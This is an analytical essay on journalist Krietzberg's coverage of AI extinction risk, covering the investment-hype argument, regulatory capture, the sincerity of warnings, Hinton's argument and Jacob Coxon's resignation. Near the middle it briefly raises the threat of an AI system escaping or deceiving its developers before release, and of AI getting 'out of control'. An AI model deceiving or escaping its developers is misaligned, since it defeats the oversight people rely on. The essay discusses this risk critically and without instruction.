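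His case against AGI also relies on theory. In the Nobel article, he cites a team of cognitive scientists who concluded that building human-level AGI is "intractable", one of whom said that natural resources would run out long before anyone got close. Nobody has built such a machine, so no experiment on one supports the claim. The claim could still be right, since physicists can rule out a perpetual motion machine without building one. But if theory can show that AGI will never exist, Krietzberg can't dismiss the argument that AGI would be dangerous merely because it is theoretical.

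## Does he argue that talk of doom serves the industry, and how does he treat those who warn?

Krietzberg has argued that frightening claims help AI companies raise money, and he believes that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. He has quoted people who call the warnings a ploy, but he doesn't seem to have made that accusation himself. Nor has he clearly argued that companies use fear of extinction to get rules that suit them. Critics often treat these claims as one, although they can conflict. An executive who invents a danger to impress investors is lying, but an executive can also warn of a danger honestly and find that investors like hearing about it.

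### Fear as an investment strategy

The best evidence of Krietzberg's view is an April 2026 Puck article about the AI industry's public relations trouble. The article is paywalled, but Josh Marshall summarised it at Talking Points Memo, the political news site he founded. By Marshall's account, company leaders gave AI a bad reputation by spending years telling everyone that their product would take away half the population's jobs and quite possibly lead to human extinction. Marshall writes that Krietzberg "correctly notes" that this talk was "an investment strategy" as well as bad messaging.

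Marshall then explains why this strategy works. Venture capitalists back many start-ups and expect a few successes to pay for the rest, so they are afraid of missing one. Founders who want their money therefore benefit from saying their product will overturn whole industries. Marshall mixes summary with comment, so it is unclear how much of this explanation is Krietzberg's. Marshall's further claim that this way of investing breeds a "feral mentality" in the people at the top is his own, so it isn't evidence of what Krietzberg thinks.

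Krietzberg had shared a similar complaint in July 2025, when he reposted a message endorsing the view that venture capitalists, with help from gullible journalists, had confused useful automation with sentience "to make money". But a repost is weak evidence of a person's opinion, and that complaint was about exaggerated abilities rather than warnings.

Other commentators made the investment argument around the same time. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". In June, according to Fortune (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argued that executives had wanted to dazzle investors and terrify businesses into adopting AI quickly. His examples included Dario Amodei's prediction that, within five years, half of all junior office jobs could disappear and one worker in five could be unemployed.

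That example suits the argument much better than extinction does. A company that expects to replace half of all junior office workers is telling investors how big its market is, since employers already pay those workers' wages. If it warns that its product might kill everyone, it is describing a risk to investors' money and lives. The warning could still help the company less directly, by implying that the product is extremely powerful, but the argument needs some evidence that investors respond to this. Krietzberg's phrase, as Marshall reports it, covers both kinds of claim without distinguishing between them.

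Olson also writes that Sam Altman spoke of "existential risk" in 2023, but that by 2026 such talk had gone out of fashion and he and his peers were warning about jobs instead. That fits the idea that executives choose whichever fear sells best, but it also suggests that extinction wasn't selling very well. And if Jacob Coxon is right that Anthropic's leaders express their fear of extinction in private and tone it down for the press, they are doing the opposite of what a sales pitch requires.

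By spring 2026 the frightening talk was hurting the industry. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reported that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric at a time when some of them faced personal attacks. This doesn't refute Krietzberg, who was writing about the same backlash. A message can appeal to investors and put off everyone else, and Krugman thinks executives noticed the second effect "only belatedly". But the profit motive explains warnings that came after the backlash less well than it explains those of 2023.

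Even if Krietzberg is entirely right about the money, a warning can be both profitable and true. Sumsub, the verification company whose figures he used in 2024, benefits from fear of deepfakes, and deepfakes are real. A financial interest is a reason to give someone's word less weight, so it makes sense to check whether people without that interest agree. Many do. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers, pointed out in 2023 that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics outside the industry. John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Geoffrey Hinton, was a Princeton professor when he signed the pause letter.

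The same check applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. In his article on the Nobel Prize, Krietzberg quotes Yann LeCun calling the idea of existential risk "preposterously ridiculous". He identifies LeCun as chief scientist at Meta but doesn't mention that Meta was building large models and had a commercial reason to want the public and legislators to agree with him.

### Do the people who warn mean it?

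Krietzberg has printed the accusation that the warnings are insincere, most plainly in Suresh Venkatasubramanian's remark that extinction risk is "a ploy by some". But in the Nobel article Venkatasubramanian also speaks of "religious fervor masked as rational thinking", and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, calls extinction risk "an article of faith". These remarks imply that the warnings are sincere, since people with religious fervour usually believe what they say, though they may be badly wrong.

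Krietzberg, writing in his own voice, calls Hinton "a major believer" in the danger and says Hinton left Google to speak about it. Nothing in the article suggests that Krietzberg doubts Hinton's honesty.

At Puck, Krietzberg returned to the beliefs of the people who build AI. On August 1, 2025, he announced a newsletter covering "superintelligence, tescrealism" and an interview with an entertainment entrepreneur. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL from the names of seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to improve or surpass human beings through technology, to reason more rigorously, or to do the most good over the very long run. Gebru and Torres argue that people who promise a paradise built by AGI and people who fear extinction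 from it have inherited much the same ideas, and that those ideas have roots in eugenics.

"Tescrealism" is a critics' term, and many of the people it describes reject it because it lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything, including whether to build AGI at all. But if an ideology does lead people to fear superintelligence, their fear is sincere, which counts against the claim that their warnings are a ploy. It isn't clear from Krietzberg's announcement whether he accepted the theory or only explained it to his readers.

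Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is better evidence of sincerity than anything available when Krietzberg quoted Venkatasubramanian. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and become his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. That answers the charge that he was promoting the company, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is correct.

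### Regulation and power

According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, accused a "doomer industrial complex" of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

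Krietzberg does not argue in the Nobel article that talk of doom serves the industry, even though he set out there to cover the debate over extinction risk at unusual length. He comes closest in the headline of a Deep View issue that he edited and introduced in early 2025. *How Big Tech is using the AI 'race'* presented the large companies as using that race "and the specter of AGI to cement" their power. The headline accuses the companies of self-interest, but "the specter of AGI" is not the same as the threat of extinction. A company can gain power from the prospect of AGI without frightening anybody, by promising that AGI will cure diseases or beat China.

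His reporting at Puck also describes companies influencing government, but toward fewer rules. In November 2025 Krietzberg wrote that the White House's "increasingly de-regulatory" approach often mirrored the language of the AI corporations. That July he had covered governments' efforts to get their citizens to use AI, and one of his interviewees later remarked that American leadership in AI is not the same as larger profits for American companies. If Krietzberg is right, the companies were getting what they wanted by talking about energy and competition, and had little need to talk about extinction.

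A California bill provides a harder test of the capture theory. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement the year before, so if he signed to bring about regulation, the company passed up a good opportunity. A believer in capture could answer that OpenAI wanted a different law, perhaps a federal licence that small competitors would struggle to obtain. Altman did propose licensing to the Senate in 2023, but this explanation would need further evidence.

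Sacks used the accusation to resist regulation, while Krietzberg thinks governments should regulate today's AI much more thoroughly. Someone who shares Krietzberg's aims has reason to be careful with the capture argument, because legislators who learn to distrust every company that asks for rules may not pass any.

### Distraction and blame

Krietzberg does assert that talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms. In the Nobel article, he first attributes this view to researchers who reject the extinction argument. Their biggest concern is that it will overshadow current harms and leave the public and regulators with a damaging misunderstanding of AI. By the end of the article, he is making the point himself. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines are evidence against the claim for the public, but not for regulators.

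Talk of doom can distract from present harms without anyone intending it or profiting from it. Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell connect it to the industry's interests in a passage that Krietzberg quotes from their reply to the pause letter. They object to language that treats automated systems as if they were people, because it "misattributes agency". Accountability, they write, lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". If people come to see a chatbot as having a will of its own, they may forget to blame the company that released it.

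This is a good objection to a company that blames its model for a biased decision. It works less well against people who warn of extinction, since many of them blame the builders by name. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives".

### Hinton's argument and Krietzberg's version of it

Krietzberg is polite about Hinton, but he doesn't describe the argument for extinction risk accurately. He writes that it assumes that human-like cognition can be computed, that such cognition will produce genuine sentience, and that the result will be a new "creature" that acts on its own, "potentially violent, volition". Some people who fear AI may think this, but the usual argument requires neither sentience nor violent intent. Nick Bostrom's hypothetical paper-clip maker, for example, would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing.

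The mistake matters because Krietzberg spends much of the article on obstacles to sentience and human-like thought. He explains that scientists understand little about consciousness, and he cites research suggesting that language and thought are separate in the brain. Both points would help rebut a claim that ChatGPT was about to become conscious. But Krietzberg reports Hinton saying at the press conference that people have no experience of "something smarter than us" and must worry about such things "getting out of control". To answer that, Krietzberg would have to show that no machine can become much more capable than people, or that people could control one that did.

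His argument that current models "struggle mightily" with situations unlike their training data is more relevant because it is about capability. That position was respectable in October 2024, but it is much harder to hold after a year in which AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Krietzberg also makes a smaller error when he writes that the pause letter called for a moratorium on the "release" of powerful models. It asked laboratories to stop training them. The difference matters to people who fear losing control of a model, because a dangerous system could escape or deceive its developers before its release.

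Hinton is the only person in the article who argues at any length that the danger is real. LeCun, Whittaker, Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and her colleagues, and a team of cognitive scientists take the other side. Krietzberg was entitled to reach a conclusion, and he stated it plainly. But readers would have learned more about the dispute if one of the people who had thought longest about the danger had answered those critics.

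### Jacob Coxon and the missing documents

Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his complaint that the companies were more focused on beating each other. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views.

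Forlini quotes Krietzberg's response that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic". Krietzberg said that Coxon had revealed no private information about the practices that worried him, and that the post was "broad ideas-based, not specific company wrongdoing".

He was right about that. As Forlini complains, Coxon shared no emails or screenshots and named no project that anyone could shut down. Axios had called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, and the word normally means someone who exposes hidden misconduct. Krietzberg's correction was useful to readers who might otherwise have assumed that Coxon had released proof of a specific offence.

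But the comment does not refute Coxon's main claims. OpenAI and Anthropic are open about trying to build extremely capable AI, so someone who thinks this is reckless can say so without leaking anything. Internal documents also might not settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

Coxon did offer some inside knowledge about what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger's own estimate was over 10% within a decade, which is more cautious than Coxon's wording might suggest. Hubinger can't speak for everyone in the industry, and unlike Coxon he still worked for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Even Hubinger's alarm might have been good for business by the logic of Krietzberg's April article, but that logic doesn't apply to Coxon, who had given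 up his shares and was saying the same thing.

Forlini writes that Krietzberg "agreed" with the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. The remarks Forlini quotes from Krietzberg are much milder. In them, he doesn't mention fear or policy, or call Coxon dishonest or wrong about the danger. Forlini saw some value in the vagueness, since other worried researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to bring evidence.

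### Advocates as subjects and as guests

Krietzberg has given organised safety advocates some space, mostly as part of the news. At TheStreet he noted that Mark Beall, who wrote the Gladstone study with two others, had set up a political committee, which readers needed to know to judge the study's independence. He also quoted Control AI welcoming the study. He cited a poll from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger regulation, in which 82% of respondents wanted slower AI development. He called the group the "Institute for AI Policy", which would have made it harder for readers to look up who ran the poll.

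He was evidently willing to trust these groups on public opinion while rejecting what most of them fear. These positions are consistent because people can want slower development over concerns about jobs, deepfakes or power bills, and a poll showing that they want it is not evidence that AI will kill them.

In his long interviews, Krietzberg has mostly talked to people who do not campaign about extinction risk. He hosted the first 20 episodes of The Deep View's podcast, and at least 17 had such a guest. Ten of those 17 guests worked for companies, and their subjects ranged from fraud detection to programmable plants. Gary Marcus, the first guest according to The Deep View, came closest to being a campaigner. He had signed the pause letter and wanted Congress to regulate AI, but he shared Krietzberg's doubts about AGI, and the episode's outline lists segments called "No AGI by 2027" and "We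 shouldn't stop AI". Krietzberg interviewed Marcus again at Puck in August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5, and a week later interviewed a cognitive scientist at Amazon who was trying to build AGI.

He did bring up extinction with his podcast guests. The Deep View lists a segment of about seven and a half minutes on "X-Risk and the safety debate" in a March 2025 episode, but the guest was Igor Jablokov, who founded a company that sells AI to businesses. The following week's guest was David Cox, a vice president at IBM, in an episode titled "Tools, not gods" with a segment called "AGI is a distraction". IBM sells AI tools, so Cox had a commercial interest in that message too.
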